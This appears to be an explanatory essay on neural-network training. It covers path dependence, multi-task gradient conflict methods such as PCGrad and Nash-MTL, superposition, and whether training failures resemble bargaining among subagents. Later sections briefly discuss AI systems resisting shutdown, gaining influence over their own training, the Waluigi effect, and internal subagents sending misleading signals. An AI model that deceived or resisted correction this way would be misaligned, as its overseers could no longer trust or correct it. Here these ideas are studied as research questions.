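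Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because all the networks start near ignorance and most end near the right answers. But they also deviate from the shortest route in similar ways. Mao and colleagues suggest that networks of all kinds learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) analyzes linear networks mathematically and attributes the shared path to the structure of the task rather than to inflexible networks.

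Networks whose predictions follow the same path during training may still have different circuits. Mao and colleagues found no such common path in the weights of networks that started from different random values. Their comparison also gives little weight to rare cases, so two of the grammar networks that follow different rules would look almost identical on a test set where nearly every sentence fits both rules.

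### Can training move between solutions?

Another possible reason for low path dependence is that low-loss paths connect the solutions in weight space, so training could drift from one to another. Researchers call this mode connectivity and have found simple such paths between many separately trained networks.

In the smallest network from earlier, with output $uv$ and loss $(1-uv)^2$, the settings $u=v=1$ and $u=2,\ v=0.5$ both have zero loss, as does every point on the curve $uv=1$ between them. But no low-loss path leads from $u=v=1$ to $u=v=-1$, because every path between them passes through a point where $uv=0$ and the loss is 1. These two settings give the same output, so a loss barrier between two networks doesn't show that they behave differently.

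Connected solutions reduce path dependence only if something pushes the weights along the path between them. Along the curve $uv=1$ the gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent stops wherever it reaches the curve, and the final weights depend on where it started. A little weight decay adds a slope along the curve and moves the weights close to $u=v=1$, which removes this dependence on the starting point.

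Most research on mode connectivity ignored how the connected networks make their predictions. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) raises the question of whether simple low-loss paths also connect networks that rely on different mechanisms, and whether engineers could use such paths to switch a network to the mechanism they want. Zhao and colleagues cite *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja and others, 2023) as evidence that separate runs can cluster by the shortcuts they learn, which gives some reason to expect difficulties.

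### Is path dependence low for loss and high for everything else?

One proposed summary is that path dependence is low for loss but moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. The seed studies mostly support the claim about loss. Zhao and colleagues found that the distribution of loss on general text across seeds had a single peak, and the repeated pre-training runs had similar average scores. The two unstable runs are exceptions, and so are the networks in the previous section that did permanently worse after training on blurred images.

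Loss is also an average, which hides differences in rare skills. Suppose a skill matters for one word in 10,000, and a model without it has an extra loss of 2 on each of those words. Its average loss is only 0.0002 higher, which is easy to miss among the ordinary differences between runs. Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

The claim about representations is too broad. In modular addition, networks learned the same features by two different routes, and language models from repeated training runs encoded grammatical information to a similar degree. Networks differed in how compactly they stored features, when they acquired a skill, and which rule they applied where the training data allowed more than one. A better summary is that the path matters most for whatever the training objective leaves undecided, and for skills that a network has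 only just enough size or training time to learn. Fewer skills should be this borderline as models grow, as happened in several of these experiments. Growth won't necessarily reduce the path's effect on what the objective leaves undecided, since the six-layer grammar networks split more clearly between the two rules than the three-layer ones did.

### What agreement between seeds leaves open

Even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't show whether an early intervention could change the outcome. If an alternative outcome occurs in a quarter of all runs, ten runs will miss it about 6% of the time. If it occurs once in $10^{15}$ runs, random starting weights will almost never produce it, but a simple deliberate intervention still may.

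One critic of the view that training is path-independent gives the example of a network 500 units wide that separates two groups of points. If the first 100 or so steps of training include an extra penalty on the size of the weights, the network learns a different boundary from the one it learns in normal training, and keeps it for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty is removed. A defender of that view accepts that such interventions probably work, but wouldn't call this path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference among the runs that ordinary training produces. The defender's definition is the useful one for an engineer who wants to know whether two ordinary runs will match, but it leaves out the main issue for somebody who wants to steer a network early in training or who fears that a small mistake will have lasting effects.

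Interventions during training have lasting effects in some experiments but not in others. Mao and colleagues first trained some networks on random labels, which took their predictions far from the usual path, but the networks quickly rejoined it when trained on the true labels. In the earlier experiments, long blurring of the training images did lasting damage, and long suppression of BERT's grammatical attention stopped it from developing in the usual way. Brief suppression improved BERT, but the improvement had disappeared by 300,000 steps. These results are roughly what Hebbar and Hubinger would expect if networks fall into stable clusters, where the effect of a small disturbance fades and a large enough one moves the network permanently into another cluster.

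## Do parts of a network ever have conflicting interests?

The earlier examples treated the parts of a network as players with the same payoff, because training adjusts every weight according to its effect on one loss. But that loss is usually an average over many examples, and often a sum over several tasks. The network in a self-driving car may have to detect lanes, other vehicles and free space. When these tasks share weights, a change to those weights that helps one task can harm another.

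The simplest case has one weight $w$ and two tasks, with losses

$$L_A=(w-1)^2,\qquad L_B=(w+1)^2 .$$

If $w$ starts at 2, lowering it to 1 reduces both losses. Between −1 and 1, any change in $w$ helps one task and harms the other. Training on the sum of the losses takes $w$ to 0, where each task has a loss of 1. If task A counts three times as much as task B, training takes $w$ to 0.5, where A has a loss of 0.25 and B has a loss of 2.25.

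The conflict here is between terms in the loss, and it can extend to circuits. If only task A uses a circuit, only A's loss updates it, so that circuit can compete for shared weights with one that only task B uses.

### When do gradients conflict?

With many weights, we can compare the tasks' gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if their inner product is negative. (The inner product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results.) A small gradient descent step of size $\eta$ for task $i$ changes the loss of task $j$ by about

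$$-\eta\; g_i\cdot g_j ,$$

so if the inner product is negative, a step that helps one task harms the other.

A setting of the weights is Pareto optimal if no other setting lowers one task's loss without raising another's. Gradients can only be used to test for a weaker, local condition called Pareto stationarity. A setting is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the task gradients is zero, which means no direction slopes downward for every task. In the one-weight example, every setting from −1 to 1 is Pareto stationary. At $w=0.5$, for instance, the slopes are −1 for A and 3 for B, and their average is zero when A has weight three quarters and B has weight one quarter.

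In *TRINITY* (2026), which trains a network to find the highlights of videos, the gradients of three losses conflicted early in training and then became almost unrelated. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that the gradients for writing a medical report and those for related clinical tasks had a negative inner product 53.8% of the time. But two unrelated gradients in a large network would also have a negative inner product about half the time, usually a tiny one compared with their lengths. The frequency of conflict therefore means little unless we also know its strength.

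*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that tasks interfere much more when a language model learns to imitate given answers than when it learns from rewards. In the reward method it analyses, the model writes several answers to each question, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. The differences from the average add up to zero, so any push on the model's weights that all the answers share cancels out, which leaves less to conflict with other tasks.

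### Three ways to combine gradients

Researchers have developed many methods that use each task's individual gradient to choose a step. In the examples below, each vector is a task's gradient with its signs reversed, which is the direction that lowers that task's loss fastest.

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes the part of each vector that points against the other. For example, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(-2,2)$ have an inner product of −2. Their sum is $(-1,2)$, and a step in that direction raises the first task's loss. PCGrad changes the vectors to $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,2)$. A step along their sum, $(0.5,2.5)$, lowers both losses.

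For a short step of fixed length, the plain sum still lowers the total loss faster, at a rate of 2.24 compared with 1.77 for the PCGrad direction. Yu and colleagues agree that conflict alone does no harm, because adding the gradients gives the right direction for the summed loss. They expect problems when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss curves sharply. A step may then help the dominant task less, and harm the other task more, than the gradients alone would suggest.

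*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) applies multiple-gradient descent to neural networks. This method finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the task gradients. If the vector is zero, the parameters are Pareto stationary and training stops. Otherwise, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers every task's loss.

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat the choice of each step as a negotiation. Each task is a player, its payoff is the rate at which the step lowers its loss, and if the players don't agree, the weights stay where they are. The method, Nash-MTL, chooses the step $\Delta$ that maximises the product of the gains,

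$$(g_1\cdot\Delta)(g_2\cdot\Delta)\cdots(g_K\cdot\Delta),$$

among all steps up to a fixed length. John Nash proved that this is the only rule with four properties: it wastes no possible gain, treats the players symmetrically, ignores options that nobody would have chosen, and doesn't depend on the units in which each player's payoff is measured.

Suppose the vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. A step $(a,b)$ gives the first task a gain of $a$ and the second a gain of $2b$. For a fixed length, the product $2ab$ is largest when $a=b$, so Nash-MTL steps along $(1,1)$. These are the gains for a step of length 1:

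| Method | Direction | Gain, task 1 | Gain, task 2 | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 2) | 0.45 | 1.79 | 0.80 |
| Nash-MTL | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

PCGrad would use the plain sum here, since the gradients don't conflict. If we multiplied the second task's loss by ten, the plain sum would point along $(1,20)$, but Nash-MTL would still step along $(1,1)$. With two tasks, Nash-MTL always rescales the gradients to the same length and adds them. With more tasks, it gives extra weight to a task that the others hinder.

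### What the first tests found

These methods did well in their developers' experiments. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on tasks such as opening a window and pressing a button. With PCGrad, a single network learned all 10 tasks in one set and about 70% of the 50 in another. Without it, a shared network learned fewer than half the tasks in either set. Separate networks eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger.

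Navon and colleagues reported that Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time on a set of 10 robot tasks, compared with 49% for ordinary shared training and 90% for separate networks. They also trained networks to predict 11 properties of molecules. A single network for all 11 did worse than separate networks, by an average of 178% when trained on the plain sum of the losses and 62% when trained with Nash-MTL.

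On the molecules, a much simpler method was only 78% worse than separate networks. It minimises the sum of the logarithms of the losses, which corrects for differences in the losses' sizes but not for conflicts between their gradients. Much of Nash-MTL's advantage on this problem may therefore come from balancing the tasks rather than from resolving conflicts between them.

### Does a weighted sum do as well?

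In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to the plain sum. They gave every method standard measures against overfitting, such as weight decay, and stabilised the robot training by scaling the rewards better. None of the special methods they tested, which did not include Nash-MTL, consistently beat the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and multiple-gradient descent took more than a week.

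When the researchers removed the measures against overfitting from a 40-task image problem, training on the plain sum of the task losses quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, as did most of the special methods. Little conflict between the tasks therefore remained in training. This fits *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), which explains that in a wide enough network a single parameter setting can be best for every task, and any choice of task weights then leads to it. Tasks conflict only when the network is too small to fit them all.

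Kurin and colleagues also show that special methods can stop too early. In the one-weight example, multiple-gradient descent from $w=2$ stops at $w=1$, because going further would raise task A's loss. From $w=-2$ it stops at $w=-1$, so the starting point determines which task gets its best result. The total loss at either point is 4, whereas gradient descent on the plain sum reaches $w=0$ from either side, where the total is 2. PCGrad and Nash-MTL can also stop where the summed loss could still fall, although Yu and colleagues expect the noise in stochastic gradients to prevent this for PCGrad in practice.

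Minimizing a weighted sum of task losses can miss Pareto-optimal trade-offs. Suppose a network can reach only three pairs of losses: $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.6)$. The third pair is Pareto optimal, but no weighted sum selects it. For any task weights that add up to 1, its weighted loss is 0.6, while at least one of the other pairs has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. If the losses are convex, every Pareto-optimal trade-off minimizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

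Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained language models to translate English into two other languages and looked for compromises between the two that ordinary training misses. Each ordinary run used a fixed share of French examples, between 10% and 90%, and together these runs traced a curve of trade-offs between the two languages' training losses. Five multi-task optimization methods, including PCGrad and multiple-gradient descent, only reached points already on that curve. In most runs, the weights these methods gave the tasks barely changed during training.

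A larger network improved the whole curve. Xin and colleagues found that a model four times as deep, trained on a fixed mixture, took more steps per second than the original model trained with multiple-gradient descent, which takes extra time to compute a separate gradient for each task. They also warn that the choice of step size can distort comparisons. When they searched only a coarse set of step sizes, results varied six to seven times as much as between random seeds.

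### The reply from harder problems

Gama and Grassi (2025) challenged these conclusions in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, arguing that the test problems had been too easy. They started with a street-scene problem on which the plain sum does well, then added a third task and more types of object to recognise. The plain sum fell behind as the problem became harder. The table gives average performance relative to separate networks, so higher is better.

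| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

The special methods clearly beat equal weights, but fixed weights came close to matching them. Gama and Grassi got these fixed weights by running a special method, averaging the task weights it produced, and training again with those averages held constant. So most of the benefit seems to come from finding good weights, with little added by adjusting them at every step. But fixed weights can be less reliable. One set taken from a Nash-MTL run on the molecules gave results between about −50% and −95%.

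*AutoScale* (2025) cites several large studies in which weighted sums did as well as special methods or better, and identifies the computation needed to find the weights as the main remaining problem. Its method tries to find them within a single training run. Special methods also take too much memory for large language models when they store a full gradient for every task. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) avoids this by resolving conflicts between languages in one block of parameters at a time.

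The choice of optimizer also affects the comparison. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) finds that Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, handles several tasks well by itself. In *MOON* (2026), training with Muon and a plain weighted sum gave 95.11% accuracy on overlapping digits, compared with 95.65% for the paper's own multi-task method. Combining Muon with multiple-gradient descent lowered accuracy to 94.13%.

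### Does reducing conflict help?

In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether conflict harms the trained network, using a small transformer that learned both to draw coloured 5×5 grids from descriptions and to answer questions about them. Across 63 runs with different methods, data mixtures and seeds, the amount of conflict early in training hardly predicted the final average score on the two tasks (correlation −0.20, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to 0.08). In a separate set of runs, removing more and more of the conflict hardly changed the final result.

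The problem is small and artificial. With five of the seven methods, the network learned to draw the grids nearly perfectly, so those five methods differed mainly in how well the network answered the questions. Even so, the experiment tests cause and effect, which most earlier work did not.

Gama and Grassi seem to disagree, since they found that equal weights did worst on problems where the tasks' gradients were least alike. But they compared different problems, while Jiang and colleagues compared runs on the same problem. Dissimilar gradients may therefore be a sign that tasks are hard to combine, even if making the gradients more alike doesn't make the tasks easier to combine.

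### Features that compete for space

Conflict can also arise within a single task. A network represents many features of its input, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a date. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share dimensions and interfere with one another.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies this in small models by giving each feature a capacity between 0 and 1, roughly the share of a dimension it has to itself. The capacities sum to at most the number of dimensions. At the minimum of the loss, giving a little more capacity to any feature with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 would lower the loss by the same amount. Very important features get a full dimension, and very unimportant ones get no capacity.

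As an illustration, let three features have capacities $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$, and let the loss be

$$3(1-C_1)^2+(1-C_2)^2+0.5\,(1-C_3)^2 .$$

When the three features share one dimension, their best capacities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A little more capacity would lower the loss at a rate of 1.5 for either of the first two features, but only 1 for the third. With two dimensions, the best capacities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the rate is 0.6 for all three. A feature gets capacity only if the first bit of it would lower the loss faster than this common rate, which falls as the network gets larger.

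The features compete for capacity, but each gets it only according to how much it lowers the shared loss. A feature may get none simply because representing it would lower the loss less than representing the others.

Gradient descent may still miss the best allocation if a feature becomes more valuable the more capacity it has. Suppose two features with capacities $C_1$ and $C_2$ share one dimension and reduce the loss by $C_1^2$ and $1.2\,C_2^2$. If the first has the whole dimension, moving a little capacity to the second raises the loss, although moving all of it would lower the loss by 0.2. Training can therefore get stuck with whichever feature the network learned first, which is another coordination failure.

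### Learning one skill at a time

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its own actions, so what it can already do affects what it learns next. For example, an agent might choose between two actions, only one of which earns a reward of 1, with a single weight setting the probability $p$ of that action through the logistic function. The expected reward then has a slope of $p(1-p)$ in that weight. At $p=0.01$ the slope is only about 0.01, because the agent almost never earns the reward. If training instead showed the agent the right answer and used the logistic loss, the slope of the loss would have magnitude 0.99.

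Now suppose the agent is learning two skills with shared weights, and starts with success rates of 20% and 1%. The slope for the first skill is about 16 times as large as the slope for the second, so the first skill dominates the updates. If these updates also lower the second success rate to 0.5%, the slope for the second skill halves. The second skill can recover only once the first is almost fully learned and its slope has become small.

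Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) study this effect in *Ray Interference* and show how it relates to saddle points. The effect can produce a series of plateaus on which the agent learns only one thing at a time, even when learning several together would be better. In the earlier example with two separate pairs of weights, the slower pair also learned later, but the faster pair did not interfere with it.

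When Yu and colleagues trained a network on two robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button, the tasks' gradients often conflicted and differed greatly in size until the network began to learn the second task.

### Conflict settled by decree

In ordinary training, engineers settle all these conflicts in advance by choosing how much each task and example counts in the loss. They may choose badly, as the molecule results with equal weights show.

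Methods such as Nash-MTL replace the fixed weights with a formula, which the training program still applies by itself. The tasks' interests do conflict, but a task can no more hide what it would gain or refuse a step than a circuit can, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here either. (Subagents with goals of their own might hide information or hold out for a better step, but a task is only a term in the loss.)

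*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies Nash's bargaining solution to actual parts of a network. The players are experts, which are alternative blocks of weights, and the network uses only a few of them for each input. Here too, a formula calculates the agreement without any negotiation between the experts.

Engineers can give each task something like a veto by requiring every step to help all of them. In the one-weight example, multiple-gradient descent then stops at $w=1$, although moving to 0 would lower task B's loss by 3 and raise task A's by only 1. The pizza committee is similar, since its members block any change that leaves one of them worse off. If A and B were people, B could pay A to accept the move and both would be better off, but there is no such payment between tasks. Gradient descent on the plain sum of the losses moves to 0, and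 nothing offsets the rise in A's loss.

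## Do these failures amount to inefficient bargaining?

Gradient descent can leave two weights at zero even though raising both would lower the loss. Similarly, a buyer and a seller can fail to trade even though both would gain. Whether these are the same kind of failure depends on their causes. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem on failed trades relies on four conditions: the two sides have separate interests, each has private information, each may refuse to take part, and no outsider puts in money.

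### The conditions one at a time

The parts of a network trained on a single loss clearly don't have separate interests, and without those, the other conditions cause much less inefficiency. The buyer and seller in the price-naming game miss worthwhile trades because each tries to get a better price. If they cared only about their total gain, they could name their true values and trade whenever the buyer's was higher. Each would still have private information and could still refuse, but neither would have a reason to mislead the other.

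Circuits trained on one loss are in the couple's position. Tasks with separate losses do conflict, but engineers settle those conflicts in advance when they weight the tasks.

Private information has a partial counterpart in training, because the gradient leaves out the cross terms. The counterpart is only partial because a buyer already knows what the object is worth and has a reason not to say, whereas the obstacle in training is the amount of computation needed to find the answer. In the two-weight example, the training program could find the better corner by running the network once with both weights set to 1, but a large network has far too many joint changes to try.

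Training has no budget to balance, so the ban on subsidies has no direct counterpart. But engineers can imitate a subsidy by adding a temporary term to the loss. In the two-weight example, where the change in the loss is $0.1a+0.1b-ab$, subtracting $0.2a$ changes the slope for $a$ at zero to $-0.1$, so $a$ rises. Once $a$ passes 0.1, the slope for $b$ turns negative and $b$ rises too. The engineers can remove the extra term as soon as $a+b$ exceeds 0.2, because ordinary gradient descent reaches the good corner from there.

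A subsidy for buyers and sellers can't be temporary in this way, because each new buyer is just as tempted to understate the object's value, and each new seller to overstate it.

### A veto that protects nobody

Gradient descent with small steps doesn't make a change that raises the loss now, even if later changes would more than make up for it (random noise can cause exceptions). This resembles a veto in favour of the status quo. A weight can't refuse an update, so this is the closest thing in training to a right to refuse.

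We can compare it with a real veto in a pizza example from *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), an essay by John Wentworth and a colleague. John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. They value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David would refuse to trade anchovy for pepperoni. So if they have mushroom and can only get to pepperoni through anchovy, they stay with mushroom.

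The two weights at zero are stuck for a similar reason, because every route to the better corner begins with a rise in the loss. But John's refusal protects him, since he would be worse off and David better off if the swaps stopped at anchovy. By contrast, if both weights rose to 0.1 and stopped there, the loss would be 0.01 higher, which would be equally bad for every part.

The two kinds of veto also differ in whether they block a direct move to the final outcome. The committee in *Why Subagents?* refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom even directly, because one member would be worse off with mushroom. *Why Subagents?* stresses that the committee isn't indifferent, since an indifferent diner would swap back and forth as long as it cost nothing. The two-weight example has no such obstacle to a direct move. If the training program moved both weights to 1 in a single step, the loss would fall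 by 0.8 and no part would be worse off.

John and David's case falls between training and bargaining. They would both accept a direct swap from mushroom to pepperoni, but as in training, they can't reach this shared gain through intermediate steps. They get stuck because their interests differ at the halfway point, as in bargaining.

### Would capable subagents make a deal?

Wentworth once thought that a group of agents with ordinary preferences would often pass up gains like this. Suppose Alice and Bob make up a small market, and a merchant offers them two trades. In the first, Alice gives up 1 pepper and Bob gets 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gets 3 peppers and Bob gives up 2 mushrooms. Alice blocks the first trade and Bob blocks the second, although the two trades together would have left them with 2 more peppers and the same number of mushrooms.

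Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objected that Alice and Bob could accept both trades and Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them 1 pepper better off. Even without side payments, they could agree on a policy in advance. Suppose they know they will get one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains \$1,000,000 and Bob loses \$1, and in the other, Bob gains \$1,000,000 and Alice loses \$1. If both promise to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain almost \$500,000. Soares therefore expects a group of sufficiently capable agents to find some way to collect guaranteed gains.

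This persuaded Wentworth, and *Why Not Subagents?* develops the idea into a contract between John and David. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If they are equally likely to face either offer, then with both vetoes they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. Under the contract they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth 2 to John and 2.5 to David.

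The simple contract doesn't always work. If they are offered pepperoni while they have anchovy three times as often as they are offered anchovy while they have mushroom, the contract lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. The essay solves this by making the contract partly random. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, they get anchovy exactly as often as before, and pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Both averages then rise by 0.25.

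According to the essay, a group that can make any contract it likes won't end up with a worse deal than it could have had unless bargaining breaks down, which is a large exception. A commenter on the essay points out that contracts can be expensive to make, and that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem gives a reason even free ones may fail. If John doesn't know how much David likes anchovy, David can exaggerate to get better terms. The essay itself says that John and David may not find terms they both like if they disagree about which offers are likely.

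Another objection is that side payments may be hard to arrange inside a mind. Closely related subagents could deal with each other directly, but a payment between distant ones would have to pass through a chain of intermediaries, each of which would need a reason to take part. A peasant in medieval France would have had the same trouble sending \$10 to a peasant in China. A mind might manage one important trade like this, but it couldn't easily arrange thousands of different ones at once.

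Agents may also be able to avoid waste without a contract. Elliot Thornley, who wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, suggests a rule in the same comments. An agent should rule out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is better by at least one member's standards and no worse by anyone else's. If John and David know that the pepperoni offer will follow the anchovy offer, this rule stops them from staying with mushroom, and they still don't need a fixed ranking of mushroom and anchovy. Wentworth replied that real agents don't know in advance which trades they will be offered, and Thornley answered that the rule also works with probabilities.

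These arguments concern agents that can foresee offers, make promises and care about the result. None of the proposed remedies would help the two weights at zero. Alice has to give Bob a pepper because otherwise only she would gain, but both weights have the same payoff, so no compensation is needed. They need to move together, and weights can't make or keep an agreement to do so.

### Gradient descent as the designer

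*Why Not Subagents?* suggests that something farsighted, possibly stochastic gradient descent, could shape a committee's preferences before trading starts. Gradient descent could plausibly be farsighted about behaviour, because the loss can score a whole sequence of actions, but it isn't farsighted about the weights themselves.

Suppose an agent with a single scale of value has a mushroom pizza worth 3. It can swap that for an anchovy pizza worth 2, then swap the anchovy pizza for a pepperoni pizza worth 5. If it accepts the first swap with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, its expected payoff is

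$$3+p\,(3q-1).$$

The slope is $3q-1$ for $p$ and $3p$ for $q$. If both probabilities start at 0.5, both slopes are positive, so training produces an agent that accepts a temporary loss for a later gain. If both start at 0.1, the slope for $p$ is $-0.7$, and training drives $p$ to zero before $q$ has risen much. The agent then keeps its mushroom pizza permanently.

The finished agent turns down anchovy just as John does, although it contains no subagent that dislikes anchovy. An agent's refusal to trade is therefore weak evidence that it is a committee of subagents.

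### Subagents that arrived early

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* offers a better basis for the analogy, because it assumes that subagents have something at stake. It has three premises. First, an agent's goals act like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests, including their survival. Second, the agent also has a higher-level goal of making its other goals more systematic, and bargaining with this goal shapes how the others develop. Third, outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, though they affect the goals' bargaining positions and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

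On these premises, an early and fairly simple subagent could keep its influence after much more capable ones develop, because it secured that influence beforehand. Ngo compares this to the effect of his childhood goals on what he does now. This outcome resembles entrenchment, but Ngo's early subagent persists because later ones respect its claims, whereas an early circuit can persist without any agreement because it has weakened the learning signal for competing circuits.

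One objection is that gradient descent updates subagents without their consent. If changing a subagent lowers the loss, training changes it, regardless of any deal it has made with the others. Ngo replies that AI systems may in the long run gain influence over how they are trained. That would make bargaining relevant to training, but only in systems that already contain subagents able to use that influence. Such influence wouldn't explain why a six-unit student network stops at a bad minimum.

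Ngo concedes that the premise about self-interested subagents becomes less plausible for smaller parts. He thinks it could hold for something as large as a broad worldview within an AI system. The parts known to get stuck in training are mostly single units and small circuits, where his account is weakest.

Subagents would also have difficulty making binding agreements. A capable subagent would be under pressure to break a burdensome promise made when the system understood much less, and the early subagent might have been too simple to predict whether the promise would last. Ngo suggests that a system might keep such promises because breaking them would give its future self a reason to break the promises it makes now. He describes the whole picture as speculative and vague, and no experiments support it yet.

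### Splitting a network on paper

A mathematical version of the idea exists, but it doesn't show that trained networks contain such subagents. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a text. The outcomes that an agent makes likely count as the ones it favours. A group of agents forms a larger agent with the distribution

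$$P(o)\propto P_1(o)^{\beta_1}P_2(o)^{\beta_2}\cdots P_n(o)^{\beta_n},$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1. A member benefits from joining if the group's distribution gives it a higher average score than its own does. Its score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that it assigns to that outcome.

For example, suppose two members both give outcome X a probability of 0.6. One gives Y a probability of 0.3999 and Z a probability of 0.0001, and the other does the reverse. Each almost rules out the other's second choice, so with equal weights the group gives X a probability of about 0.98. Each member's average score rises by about 0.07, so both benefit by this measure.

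Lee and colleagues prove that such mutual benefit is possible only with three or more outcomes. Some sets of agents can't form a mutually beneficial group no matter how they are weighted. A member can benefit from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, so whether everyone gains depends on how finely we divide the agents.

Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be split into any number of different subagents, from two upwards. A network's output can therefore always be described in terms of subagents, even if training has produced nothing inside the network that pursues a goal. They do not claim that these subagents correspond to identifiable circuits.

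Their analysis of the "Waluigi effect" shows how easily arithmetic can look like conflict. The effect is that training a language model to be helpful can make hostile behaviour easier to elicit. In their model, if training increases the weight of a helpful component, the weights of similar components don't fall, and the overall output stays close enough to what it was, then the weights of opposed components have to rise. They rise only because something has to offset the change, though this might look like a hostile faction defending its position.

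### Different failures need different remedies

Calling every missed joint improvement a bargaining failure would lead us to look for the wrong remedies. A network can often escape a coordination failure if something moves several of its parts at once. Random noise sometimes does this, and engineers can do it deliberately if they know which parts to move.

Forcing the parties to trade doesn't solve a bargaining problem if nobody knows whether the trade is worthwhile. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are both uniform between 0 and 1, and an official makes every pair trade. Half of the trades would be worthwhile and half harmful, for an average gain of zero. Deciding by lottery doesn't solve the problem either, because the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found also applies to random procedures.

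Adding more parts can help or hurt. A few spare units removed almost all the bad minima in the small student networks. More buyers and sellers also reduce the losses from bargaining over ordinary goods, because competition leaves each trader less room to influence the price. But economists have found that adding people increases the losses for public goods, which everyone shares. If a thousand people each have to say what a bridge is worth to them before they pay for it, each has a strong reason to understate its value, because one person's answer will hardly affect whether it gets built. Subagents that share one body or one output would face a similar problem, because the same action affects them all.

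Bargainers need better information or different incentives to trade efficiently. An outsider who could check the buyer's and seller's values could tell them when to trade. Changing who owns the object at the start can also help. If the two parties begin as equal co-owners and their values are drawn from the same probability distribution, a voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can always give the object to the one who values it more. Neither co-owner knows in advance whether they will buy or sell, so each has less to gain from overstating or understating their value.

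Remedies for inefficient bargaining have no obvious use when the parts of a network already share one loss. Engineers would do better to try a different initialization, a wider network or a temporary reward for incomplete solutions.

### Bargaining after training

The case is different if a finished network contains subagents with their own goals, because the weights are fixed and any bargaining would take place while the network processes an input. The subagents could also have private information. Backpropagation uses the activity of the whole network during training, but when the network runs, each part receives only the numbers that other parts send it. One subagent could therefore send another a misleading signal, or block a plan until the plan better served its own goal.

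Training would tend to remove such behaviour if it raised the loss and a small change to the network could make the behaviour less likely. The behaviour could survive if it appeared only in situations that were rare or absent in training, or if removing it required several changes at once. A coordination failure during training could then produce a network whose subagents bargain badly when it runs. For example, two subagents might each block one step of a useful plan. If removing either veto alone made the network do worse, gradient descent could leave both in place.

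Showing that this happens would take much more than finding two circuits with opposite effects. An experimenter would first have to show that a part pursues an outcome. If it does, strengthening it should shift the network's choices towards that outcome in many new situations, including ones where reaching it takes different actions.

The experimenter could then look for strategic use of information. A buyer might understate an object's value to get a better price, but would have no reason to if the price were fixed in advance. Similarly, a bargaining subagent should distort its signals when that helps its own goal and stop when it doesn't. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a part that is merely noisy or badly trained.

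Another test is to offer compensation. A committee member who prefers pepperoni might accept mushroom if the offer included something else they wanted. Similarly, if one part of a network blocks a plan in order to protect its own interest, the network should accept the plan once it includes enough to satisfy that part. The compensation would have to serve that part's goal specifically, because almost any system will accept an offer that is good enough overall.

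The experiments on early circuits don't establish that mechanisms bargain. Researchers showed that in BERT, the language model that learned to attend to grammatical relations, one mechanism can keep another from forming. They didn't test whether either mechanism pursued an outcome, concealed information or responded to compensation. Competition for the same learning signal could explain the result without any of these.
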